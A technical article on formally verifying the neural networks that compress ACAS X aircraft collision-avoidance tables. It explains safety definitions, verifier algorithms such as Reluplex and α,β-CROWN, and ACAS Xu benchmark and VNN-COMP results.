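# Verifying neural-network controllers that replace a safety-checked policy: the case of aircraft collision advisories

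## The advisory table, the network that replaces it and the meaning of safe

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, instructs the pilot or autopilot to manoeuvre. It works in roughly the last minute before impact, after airspace design and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. The aircraft that carries the system is the *ownship*, and the aircraft it must avoid is the *intruder*. The instruction is an *advisory*, such as "climb at least 1,500 ft/min" or "turn left at 3 degrees per second". The advisory "clear of conflict" means that the ownship need not manoeuvre.

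Engineers judge these systems by near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically at the same time. NMACs are used as a proxy for real collisions because a simulator can detect them while treating both aircraft as points. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review from Stanford University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, cites an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten ends in a collision.

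Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which projects flight paths forward and picks a manoeuvre by hand-written rules. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), replaces the rules with a very large table of scores. Its variants share this design. ACAS Xa issues climb and descend advisories to the aircraft that now carry TCAS, and ACAS Xo adds modes for special operations such as closely spaced parallel approaches. ACAS Xu is for larger unmanned aircraft, ACAS sXu is for smaller ones, and ACAS Xr is for helicopters. These three can also issue turn advisories.

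*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) proposed storing the table as a neural network, which takes far less memory. A network can be tested in millions of simulated encounters, but distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so simulations can't cover every combination. Verification aims to prove that the network is safe across the whole range of encounters. Such a proof requires a definition of "safe", which depends on the table.

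### How the table gets its scores

ACAS X is based on a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. A *state* $s$ describes the encounter, and an *action* $a$ is one of the advisories. The transition model $T(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that state $s'$ follows one time step after advisory $a$ in state $s$. The reward $R(s,a)$ puts a large penalty on an NMAC and smaller penalties on alerting, strengthening an advisory and reversing it.

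For climb and descend advisories, the state has five variables: the altitude difference, the vertical rates of the two aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time $\tau$ until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. For turn advisories, it has seven: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, both speeds, the previous advisory, and the time $\tau$ until the aircraft lose vertical separation. In each case, $\tau$ reduces everything the advisory cannot influence to one number, which keeps the table small enough to compute. Designers then divide each variable into steps. VerticalCAS, an open-source imitation of an early ACAS Xa prototype, has 65 altitude differences, 39 vertical rates for each aircraft, 41 values of $\tau$ and nine previous advisories, or about 36 million states.

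The table stores a score $Q(s,a)$ for every advisory in every state. Dynamic programming fills it in by starting all scores at zero and applying the Bellman update again and again:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The score of an advisory is its immediate reward plus the expected score of the state it leads to, assuming the system chooses the best advisory from then on. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes the repeated updates converge. In an invented example with $\gamma = 1$, an NMAC subtracts 1 from the score and an alert subtracts 0.01. One second before the aircraft meet, "clear of conflict" leads to an NMAC with probability 0.6 and "climb" with probability 0.1. The scores are −0.6 and −0.11, so climbing is better. The calculation for the previous second uses −0.11 as the value of arriving in this state, and the process continues backward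 in time from the collision.

In flight, the system issues the advisory with the highest score, $\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$. Some publications use costs instead of rewards, in which case the system issues the advisory with the lowest cost.

Because sensors are imperfect, ACAS X also averages the scores over a set of weighted possible states before it picks an advisory. With several intruders, it finds each advisory's worst score across the intruders and issues the advisory whose worst score is best. Both steps require the scores themselves, not only which advisory is best, so the original networks reproduce all the scores.

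The optimisation trades collision risk against nuisance alerts, so an optimal table can still accept some risk. When a collision is unavoidable, an alert adds a penalty without reducing the risk, so the best-scoring choice is "clear of conflict". One version of VerticalCAS works around this by reusing the advisory for $\tau = 6$ seconds during the last six seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

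### Compressing the table into networks

The ACAS Xu turn table needed compression because of its size. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that dynamic programming produces hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Dropping states where the scores vary smoothly shrinks the table by a factor of 180, but the remaining 120 million states, with five scores each, still take over 2 GB. The target was under 120 MB, so that the logic could run on older certified hardware. An earlier block-compression method was sufficient for the smaller ACAS Xa tables but not for these. Memory is still too limited. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the requirement at 4 GiB or more, while the latest variants of GE Aerospace's flight management computer have 512 MB.

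The networks in question are small. With $L$ hidden layers, a network computes its approximate scores $\tilde Q$ as

$$x_0 = s, \qquad x_{i+1} = \max(0,\; W_i x_i + b_i), \qquad \tilde Q(s,\cdot) = W_L x_L + b_L$$

where the weights $W_i$ and offsets $b_i$ are all that the aircraft has to store. The step $\max(0, z)$, applied to each number in a layer, is a *rectified linear unit* or ReLU. It makes the whole network linear on each of many small regions, and verifiers exploit this.

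Training adjusts the weights until $\tilde Q$ comes close to $Q$ at the grid points. An ordinary squared error is a poor guide here, because the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores and a tiny error can swap them. Julian and his co-authors therefore used an asymmetric loss. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give a later version. With $e = \tilde Q(s,a) - Q(s,a)$, $N$ advisories and a constant $c = 40$, the penalty is:

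| Advisory | Network's score too low ($e<0$) | Network's score too high ($e\ge 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| The table's best | $c(N-1)(e^2+\lvert e\rvert)$ | $e^2$ |
| Any other | $e^2$ | $c(e^2+\lvert e\rvert)$ |

With five advisories, the loss is 120 if the network scores the best one half a point too low, and 0.25 if it scores it half a point too high. The factor $N-1$ compensates for the fact that each state has only one best advisory and several others. In the 2018 experiments, the network kept 72–74% of the table's turn advisories with a plain squared error and 90–94% with the asymmetric loss. The asymmetric loss also widened the gap between the best score and the rest, so *online costs*, adjustments that designers add to the scores during flight, no longer changed the network's choice as they changed the table's. Julian and colleagues had to retrain the network with those costs included.

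The loss penalizes wrong advisories but does not rule them out, and it measures errors only at grid points. A network can therefore have a very low loss and still issue a dangerous advisory for some inputs.

A single network of about 600,000 parameters took fifty times as long to evaluate as a table lookup. The team split it into 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine $\tau$ values and five previous advisories, and evaluation then took slightly less time than a table lookup. The 45 networks together need less than 3 MB.

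Since the ACAS X tables were not all public, Julian and Kochenderfer also built two open-source imitations, VerticalCAS for climbs and descents and HorizontalCAS for turns. Replacing the tables with networks reduced VerticalCAS from 1.22 GB to 103 KB and HorizontalCAS from 40.6 MB to 442 KB. The VerticalCAS ratio, about 12,000 to 1, overstates the compression because the table covers 39 vertical rates of the intruder, while the networks handle only an intruder in level flight. The matching slice of the table would fill about 32 MB, so the true compression is about 300 to 1. The 40.6 MB figure for HorizontalCAS also seems to cover less than the full table. It is close to the size of the scores at the eight $\tau$ values used by the networks, and the scores at all 81 values would need more than 400 MB.

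The systems standardised for flight use tables, and the networks in the verification literature are research prototypes. The 2025 review by Katz and colleagues describes the ACAS X logic as a numeric table that manufacturers load and look up, and mentions networks only as research into further compression. The scope text of EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), the standard for unmanned aircraft, also refers to "lookup tables". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) now lets large aeroplanes carry ACAS Xa in place of the current version of TCAS, and FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reported in January 2026 that US regulators had also acted to permit ACAS X. The helicopter variant has no finished standard yet. EUROCAE (2026) released a draft for comment in the spring,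 and a June list from the FAA (2026) still showed it without a document number.

### Which networks the results concern

When one paper reports "proved safe" and another "found unsafe", they usually examined different networks, or different properties of the same ones, so the results need not conflict. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved several input–output properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, later simulated the same 45 networks together with the moving aircraft and found collisions. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, found thousands of unsafe advisories in one set of VerticalCAS networks. In the same year, Julian and Kochenderfer proved that a smaller set never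 leads to an NMAC, under stated limits on how the aircraft move.

| Networks | Hidden layers | Inputs to each network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 ACAS Xu prototypes | 6 of 50 units | Distance, bearing, relative heading, both speeds | Most tested properties proved (2017); collisions found in closed loop (2022) |
| 9 VerticalCAS | 6 of 45 units | Altitude difference, both vertical rates, $\tau$ | Unsafe advisories found (2019) |
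| 9 VerticalCAS, level intruder | 5 of 25 units | Altitude difference, ownship vertical rate, $\tau$ | No NMAC reachable (2019) |
| 40 HorizontalCAS | 5 of 25 units | Intruder position and relative heading, at fixed speeds | No NMAC reachable (2019) |

Networks with the same label can still differ. The 2018 compression paper describes its 45 networks as having layers of 45 units, while the verification papers describe layers of 50. The HorizontalCAS networks in the 2019 proof take the intruder's position in $x$ and $y$ coordinates, because distance and bearing gave bounds too loose to be useful. Christensen and colleagues trained new and wider networks for both systems in 2026. A verification result for one set of networks does not carry over to another, even when both imitate the same table.

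### Four claims that sound alike

Papers on these networks make four kinds of claim. *Agreement* means the network issues the table's advisory in every state. *Relative safety* means the network's advisory is safe in every state where the table's is. *Closed-loop safety* means the network and the aircraft, acting on each other over time, never reach an NMAC. *Lower simulated risk* means NMACs are rarer with the network than with the table across a large sample of encounters.

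Agreement with the table is harder to define than it looks, for two reasons. The table holds scores only at grid points, so a claim about "every state" depends on a rule for the states in between. That rule also varies. The 2018 study uses the nearest grid point, while ACAS X interpolates between neighbouring points. The newest result, by Christensen and colleagues, guarantees full agreement at the grid points and rounds every other state to one of them.

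The other problem comes from sensor uncertainty. Suppose the sensors leave two states equally likely. The table scores climbing 10 and descending 4 in the first state, and climbing 5 and descending 10 in the second. The average is 7.5 for climbing and 7 for descending, so the system climbs. Now suppose a network scores descending 12 instead of 10 in the second state and matches the table everywhere else. The highest-scoring action in each state is the same as in the table, but the average for descending rises to 8, so the system descends. A network that agrees with the table on the best action in every state can therefore still lead to a different action when the system averages scores, unless its scores are close enough to the table's.

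Closed-loop safety is the claim passengers would care about, and it always depends on a model of how the aircraft fly. The proofs by Julian and Kochenderfer assume that accelerations and turn rates stay within narrower limits than the ones the table's designers used for optimisation. The narrower limits were necessary because a proof must rule out every possible NMAC, however improbable, while the optimisation only weighs its probability. The analysis by Bak and Tran assumes perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories and an intruder that flies straight. Those assumptions favour the network, so the collisions they found are stronger evidence against it.

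Simulation estimates risk from a sample of encounters. In 1.5 million encounters with sensor noise, the original large network had an NMAC probability of $1.272 \times 10^{-4}$, against $1.546 \times 10^{-4}$ for its table. In a second study, with 10 million encounters and a revised table, the first array of 45 networks was clearly worse than the table, at $1.846 \times 10^{-4}$ against $1.472 \times 10^{-4}$. After two rounds of improvement, the networks reached $1.451 \times 10^{-4}$, which Julian and colleagues presented as better than the table. But if every encounter carried equal weight, the two probabilities would correspond to about 1,451 and 1,472 NMACs, and chance alone would move either count by nearly 40, so it is fair to read the result as showing that the networks were as good as the table.

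The same figures show that the table also has NMACs under simulated noise and varied geometry, in around one in 7,000 encounters. A network that agreed with it perfectly would have the same ones.

### Relative safety

Write $\pi(s)$ for the table's advisory in state $s$, $\tilde\pi(s)$ for the network's, and $\text{Safe}(s)$ for the set of advisories that are safe there. The network is *relatively safe* over a set of states $S$ if

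$$\text{for every } s \in S:\quad \pi(s) \in \text{Safe}(s) \;\Rightarrow\; \tilde\pi(s) \in \text{Safe}(s)$$

The definition leaves open what makes an advisory safe. In the stricter sense, an advisory is safe if following it for the rest of the encounter avoids an NMAC. In the looser sense, an advisory is safe if the system can still avoid an NMAC by changing the advisory at the next step. Researchers call such an advisory *safeable*. Either sense can be used, provided that the same one applies to the table and the network. The flight equations determine the states in which an advisory is safe.

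Take an encounter in which "do not climb" and "descend at least 1,500 ft/min" are the only safe advisories:

| Table's advisory | Network's advisory | Agreement | Relative safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descend | Descend | Holds | Holds |
| Descend | Do not climb | Fails | Holds |
| Descend | Climb | Fails | Fails |
| Climb | Climb | Holds | Holds |
| Climb | Clear of conflict | Fails | Holds |

If the network agrees with the table in every state, relative safety holds, but the second row shows that such agreement is not necessary. A network may differ from its table in many states, most of them near the borders between advisories, without violating relative safety. In the last two rows, the network's advisory is unsafe, but relative safety still holds because the table's advisory was also unsafe. Relative safety offers no protection in such states, and an analysis of an early ACAS X table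 found some.

A stricter property closes that gap by not referring to the table. Julian and colleagues searched for states in which the network gives an unsafeable advisory although a safeable one exists. A network with no such states is also relatively safe, since a safe advisory from the table proves that one exists. If the system always issues a safeable advisory when there is one, an encounter that starts in a safeable state never reaches an NMAC, as long as the aircraft move as the model assumes. However, a network can fail this stricter test because of mistakes it copied from its table. Relative safety is therefore the right test of whether compression introduced a new danger, but the stricter property is needed to determine whether the aircraft will collide.

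### The vocabulary of verification

A *verifier* is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a forbidden output, and either proves that no input in the region produces that output or finds one that does. An *open-loop property* concerns a single run of the network. One property from the 2017 study requires a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. A *closed-loop property* concerns repeated runs as the aircraft fly. A network can satisfy every open-loop property it is checked against and still give a series of advisories that leads to a collision.

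A *counterexample* is a concrete input or encounter that violates the property. One counterexample is enough to disprove the property. It also shows where the failure occurs, so engineers can retrain the network on the counterexamples a verifier finds.

A method is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe system safe, though it may fail to verify some safe ones. Simulation is not sound, because a network can pass ten million encounters and fail in the next. The implementation of a sound method can still be unsound. The Reluplex algorithm from the 2017 paper is sound, but its program uses rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on the rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

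A method is *complete* if, given enough time, it always decides the question. For neural networks, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs in the worst case, and complete verifiers sometimes run out of time on real queries.

An *over-approximation* is a set that contains everything the real system can do, and possibly more. To build one, Julian and Kochenderfer cut the range of encounters into small cells, used a verifier to list the advisories the network can issue anywhere in a cell, and then assumed that it could issue any of them at any point in that cell. If this enlarged system never reached an NMAC, the real one could not either, but if it did reach one, the real system might still be safe. Bak and Tran also began with an approximation, a version of the system that rounds each state before running the network. When it produced collisions, they refined the rounding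 until the original system collided as well.

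## How a verifier searches a network for a forbidden output

In symbols, a verifier decides whether there is an input $x$ with

$$x \in X, \qquad y = N(x), \qquad A\,y \le b$$

$X$ is usually a box, which gives each input a lower and an upper limit. $N$ is the network, $y$ holds its outputs, and the linear inequalities $Ay \le b$ describe the forbidden outputs. The answer SAT ("satisfiable") means that some input in $X$ produces a forbidden output, so the property fails. UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the property holds.

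### From advisories to inequalities

Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks outputs five scores, for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. In these networks the lowest score wins, so, ties aside, the network issues "clear of conflict" (COC) exactly when

$$y_{COC} \le y_{WL}, \quad y_{COC} \le y_{WR}, \quad y_{COC} \le y_{SL}, \quad y_{COC} \le y_{SR}$$

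All four inequalities must hold together, so "never issue clear of conflict here" is a single query. Requiring a particular advisory, such as a strong right turn, takes more work because an output is forbidden if any of the other four advisories scores as low or lower. The verifier then has to rule out four cases, and the property holds only if all four come back UNSAT. If two advisories are acceptable, there are three cases, one for each remaining advisory scoring below both. Regions with curved borders, such as those from flight equations, do not fit this linear form without further work.

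The ReLUs make the search difficult. A ReLU $h = \max(0, z)$ is *on* when $z \ge 0$, so that $h = z$, and *off* when $z \le 0$, so that $h = 0$. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is linear and the query becomes a linear program, which solvers handle quickly. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and therefore $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, on/off patterns. Verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid checking every pattern.

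### One small network at three levels of precision

Take a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \quad h_i = \max(0, z_i), \quad m = 2.5 - h_1 - h_2$$

The output $m$ is a margin, for example the score of a forbidden advisory minus the score of a permitted one. The margin must stay positive, so the forbidden condition is $m \le 0$.

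*Interval arithmetic* pushes the limits of the inputs through the network one operation at a time. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 2, and $m$ is at least $2.5 - 2 - 2 = -1.5$. This negative bound neither rules out a failure nor reveals one. But $h_1$ can reach 2 only when $x_2$ is 1, and $h_2$ only when $x_2$ is −1, so they cannot both reach 2 at once. Interval arithmetic misses this because it ignores that both ReLUs depend on the same $x_2$.

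A *linear relaxation* keeps that connection. If $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the bent graph of the ReLU fits inside a triangle with three straight edges:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

With $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, the upper edge is $h \le z/2 + 1$. Adding the upper edges of both ReLUs cancels $x_2$ and gives $h_1 + h_2 \le (z_1 + z_2)/2 + 2 = x_1 + 2 \le 3$. The margin is therefore at least −0.5, which is tighter but still negative. The relaxation reaches −0.5 at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, for example, where it allows $h_1 = h_2 = 1.5$. The real network has $h_1 = h_2 = 1$ there and a margin of 0.5, so the point is a false alarm.

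*Splitting* removes the remaining error. It treats each ReLU separately as on and as off, which gives four linear problems:

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Margin in this case | Smallest margin | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | $2.5 - 2x_1$ | 0.5 | $x_1 = 1$ |
| On | Off | $2.5 - x_1 - x_2$ | 0.5 | $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ |
| Off | On | $2.5 - x_1 + x_2$ | 0.5 | $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$ |
| Off | Off | $2.5$ | 2.5 | Everywhere |

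The true minimum is 0.5, which proves the property.

A verifier can reach the same result with less work by combining splitting with bounds, a scheme called *branch and bound*. Suppose it splits $h_1$ first. If $h_1$ is off, the interval bound on $h_2$ alone gives $m \ge 2.5 - 2 = 0.5$, so this branch needs no further split. If $h_1$ is on, the relaxation of $h_2$ still gives only $m \ge -0.5$, so the verifier splits $h_2$ as well. It checks three cases instead of four. In a large network, one good bound near the top of the search tree can rule out an enormous number of patterns.

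A ReLU needs no split if the bounds on $z$ show that $z$ is always positive or always negative over the region. Such a ReLU is *stable* and behaves linearly. Smaller input regions and tighter bounds make more ReLUs stable.

### Simplex with lazy splitting

The 2017 solver Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. These values always satisfy the linear equations, but some may be outside their limits. Simplex repairs those one at a time, and each repair changes other variables through the equations. It stops when every value is within its limits, or when a value is outside its limits and no other variable has room to correct it. The second case proves that there is no solution.

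Reluplex stores each ReLU as two variables, $z$ and $h$, and lets them temporarily violate $h = \max(0, z)$. It repairs violated variable bounds first, then mismatched ReLUs. It splits a ReLU into on and off cases only after repairing it five times.

On the small network, the query requires $m \le 0$, so $h_1 + h_2$ must be at least 2.5. Neither can exceed 2, so Reluplex might first try $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 0.5$. The first ReLU then requires $z_1 = 2$, which forces $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and makes $z_2 = 0$. But $h_2 = 0.5$ requires $z_2 = 0.5$, and changing the inputs to achieve this violates the first ReLU again. After five repairs, Reluplex splits $h_2$ and considers the off and on cases separately. If $h_2$ is off, $h_1$ would have to be at least 2.5, which is impossible. If $h_2$ is on, the repairs fail again and Reluplex splits $h_1$. With both on, $2x_1$ would have to reach 2.5, and with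 $h_1$ off, $x_1 - x_2$ would have to reach 2.5. Neither expression can exceed 2, so the answer is UNSAT.

Two additions made this practical for 300 ReLUs. Reluplex keeps tightening the limits of variables during the search, which often shows that other ReLUs are stable. Katz and colleagues observed that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened limits often determined the state of all the rest. When Reluplex reaches a contradiction, it also identifies which earlier split caused it, and can undo several splits at once.

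### Mixed-integer programming

A general-purpose optimiser can handle the same query as a *mixed-integer program*, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable $b$, which is 1 for on and 0 for off, and a constant $M$ at least as large as any value that $z$ or $h$ can take:

$$h \ge 0, \quad h \le Mb, \quad z \le Mb, \quad z - h \le M(1-b), \quad h - z \le M(1-b)$$

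If $b = 1$, the last two inequalities force $h = z$. If $b = 0$, the second and third force $h = 0$ and $z \le 0$.

The optimiser first lets $b$ take any value between 0 and 1, solves the linear program, and then branches on a $b$ that came out as a fraction. A larger $M$ loosens the linear program, because adding the second and last inequalities gives $h \le (z + M)/2$. In the small network, $M = 2$ reproduces the upper edge of the triangle and the bound of −0.5. With $M = 1000$, the bound on the margin drops to −998.5, which gives the optimiser almost no guidance on where to split. It is therefore worth computing tight limits on every $z$ in advance.

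Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with the optimiser Gurobi on eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks, all satisfiable, with a four-hour limit. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the others. The researchers found from its logs that it timed out whenever it had to split a query into cases. Of four general-purpose logic solvers, two solved two queries each and two solved none. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds.

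### Splitting the inputs instead of the ReLUs

The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can also cut the input region into smaller boxes. On the small network, this works even with plain interval arithmetic. The verifier cuts the range of $x_2$ into eight strips of width 0.25 and leaves $x_1$ whole. In a strip where $x_2$ runs from $l$ to $u$, $h_1$ is at most $1 + u$ and $h_2$ is at most $1 - l$. The margin is therefore at least $0.5 - (u - l) = 0.25$ in every strip, which completes the proof without splitting any ReLU.

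ReluVal, the verifier in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), combines this kind of splitting with *symbolic* intervals. It passes formulas in terms of the inputs through the network instead of plain numbers, so that terms such as $x_2$ and $-x_2$ can cancel later. It uses no logic solver, and in the paper's tests it was 200 times faster on average than the solver-based methods of the time.

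ReluVal loses precision at ReLUs that can be either on or off, because it replaces their formulas with plain numbers. Its successor Neurify, introduced in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), uses a relaxation to keep a linear formula at these ReLUs. Neurify ran 20 times faster than ReluVal on average. On one ACAS Xu property, Reluplex took 23,213 seconds, ReluVal 217 and Neurify 21.

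### Bound propagation on graphics processors

The most successful recent verifiers compute linear bounds without solving linear programs. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in 2025 and 2026. For each unstable ReLU, it chooses one straight line above the graph and one below. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line can be $h = \alpha z$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

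The verifier then works backward from the output. It replaces each $h$ by whichever line gives the worst case, and each $z$ by its formula in the layer before, until only the inputs remain. On the small network,

$$m \ge 2.5 - \left(\tfrac{z_1}{2} + 1\right) - \left(\tfrac{z_2}{2} + 1\right) = 0.5 - x_1$$

The minimum of a linear formula over a box lies at a corner, and the signs of the coefficients determine which one. Here the corner is $x_1 = 1$, which gives a bound of −0.5, the same as from the triangle. The calculation consists of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound many subproblems at once.

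The tool's name refers to two kinds of adjustable numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In the example, both ReLUs lower the margin, so only the upper lines matter. Where a ReLU raises the output, the bound uses the lower line and depends on $\alpha$. Every permitted $\alpha$ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can use gradient ascent to raise the bound as far as it can. The $\beta$ values account for the splits. If a branch assumes $z \ge 0$, the verifier subtracts $\beta z$, with $\beta \ge 0$, from the function it is minimising. This cannot raise the function where the assumption holds, so the minimum over the whole box is still a valid bound for the branch, and often a better one.

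*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the developers' description of the tool. The tool also adds cutting planes, extra inequalities that exclude false alarms. For smaller networks, it can switch to mixed-integer programming, using the limits that bound propagation has already computed.

The same competition shows how much the difficulty depends on unstable ReLUs. The Relusplitter benchmark contains networks, including ACAS Xu networks, rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 of its queries. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, solved 94, although it solved every query in the standard ACAS Xu benchmark.

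### Which methods always reach an answer

Reluplex is complete because, in the worst case, it can split every ReLU and solve the finite number of linear programs that remain, as Katz and colleagues proved. Mixed-integer programming is complete for the same reason, as is branch and bound over ReLUs if the verifier solves each fully split case exactly. All three guarantees assume exact arithmetic, which the fast implementations do not use.

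Splitting only the inputs gives a slightly weaker guarantee. As the boxes shrink, the bounds approach the true values, so the search ends if the margin is positive everywhere or clearly negative somewhere. It may never end if the smallest margin equals the limit. For example, if the small network had the constant 2 instead of 2.5 and the property were $m \ge 0$, the property would hold, with a true minimum of 0. But interval arithmetic would give each strip a lower bound of $-(u - l)$, which is negative however thin the strip is.

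Bounds without splitting are sound but far from complete. In 2026, the competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation once, without splitting. It settled 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries.

### The worst case, and why five inputs help

Deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a forbidden output is NP-complete. This means that a correct guess is quick to check, and that a large family of hard problems, for which no fast general method is known, can be translated into this one. Here the guess is which ReLUs are on and which are off, and fixing them leaves only a linear program to solve.

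Katz and colleagues showed the hardness by translating 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false variables or their negations, and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Let each input be 1 for true and 0 for false, and write a negation as $1 - q$. One ReLU then evaluates a clause:

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))$$

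The output for each clause is 1 if at least one of its three terms is true, and 0 otherwise. These outputs add up to the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them, so a verifier that determines whether the sum can reach that number also solves the logic problem.

The translation must also exclude inputs between 0 and 1, but the published constraint for this does not work as printed. It requires $\max(0, \varepsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \varepsilon)$ to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$, for a small $\varepsilon$, and $x = 0.5$ satisfies it because the sum is 0. The theorem still holds, because a network can instead compute $x - \max(0, 2x - 1)$, which is zero only when $x$ is 0 or 1, and the query can require this value to be zero.

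This construction needs one network input for every logical variable, so hard cases of this kind need many inputs. With few inputs, most on/off patterns cannot occur. Each ReLU in the first layer divides the input space along a flat boundary. In five dimensions, 50 such boundaries create at most 2,369,936 pieces, far fewer than the about $10^{15}$ possible on/off combinations of 50 ReLUs. Later layers divide the pieces further, but for a fixed depth and number of inputs, the total grows only polynomially with layer width.

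Input splitting is more practical for networks with few inputs. Halving the range of every input once gives 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, but about $10^{236}$ for a network that reads 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. ReluVal always timed out on such a network once the input ranges became large.

A larger input region can also take longer to verify. Katz and colleagues tested robustness by checking whether changing every input of a fixed encounter by up to $\delta$ could change the advisory. For one encounter, proving that it could not took 6 seconds with $\delta = 0.01$, 1,331 seconds with $\delta = 0.05$ and 14,560 seconds with $\delta = 0.1$.

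### The ten ACAS Xu properties

The 2017 study tested ten properties, which have since become a standard benchmark. Property 3 covers an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, and on an almost opposite heading. The ownship's speed is at least 980 ft/s and the intruder's is at least 960 ft/s. In this region, the network must not issue "clear of conflict".

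Property 8 covers encounters in which the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for 100 seconds and the previous advisory was "weak left". The intruder is behind the ownship and to its right, on a nearly parallel course. The network must either continue with "weak left" or issue "clear of conflict".

| Property | Requirement | Networks tested | Outcome in 2017 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
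| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 394,517 |
| 2 | Same encounters: "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 82,882 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 28,156 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, slower and moving away: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 12,475 |
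| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 19,355 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 180,288 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 40,102 |
| 9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Proved | 99,634 |
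| 10 | Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 19,944 |

The 166 queries that Reluplex answered took just over ten days of computing in total. Reluplex split far fewer ReLUs than the worst case would require. The deepest chain of nested splits, averaged over the networks tested for each property, ranged from 21 to 69 out of 300 ReLUs. Property 1 alone still took about 1.5 million splits.

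The counterexample to property 8 showed a real disagreement between the network and the table it replaces. The disagreement had also appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable because these networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. After a turn advisory, they may therefore score "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away.

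### The same benchmark in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. Its organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost and give each query a time limit. The ACAS Xu benchmark now contains 186 queries, most of which check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. Its limit is 116 seconds per query, so the whole benchmark takes at most six hours.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three verifiers solved every query in the 2025 competition. Three verifiers also did so in 2026. In both years, they proved 139 properties and found 47 violated.

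| Verifier | Main approach | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation, branch and bound | 186 | 186 |
| PyRAT | Propagation of sets, input and ReLU splitting | 185 | 186 |
| Vibecheck | Mixture, with branch and bound on GPUs | – | 186 |
| NeuralSAT | Logic-solver search with bounds | 186 | 183 |
| nnenum | Propagation of sets, several levels of precision | 186 | 183 |
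| CORA | Propagation of sets, input and ReLU splitting | 183 | 184 |
| NNV | Propagation of sets, increasing precision | 110 | 177 |

Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it came second overall.

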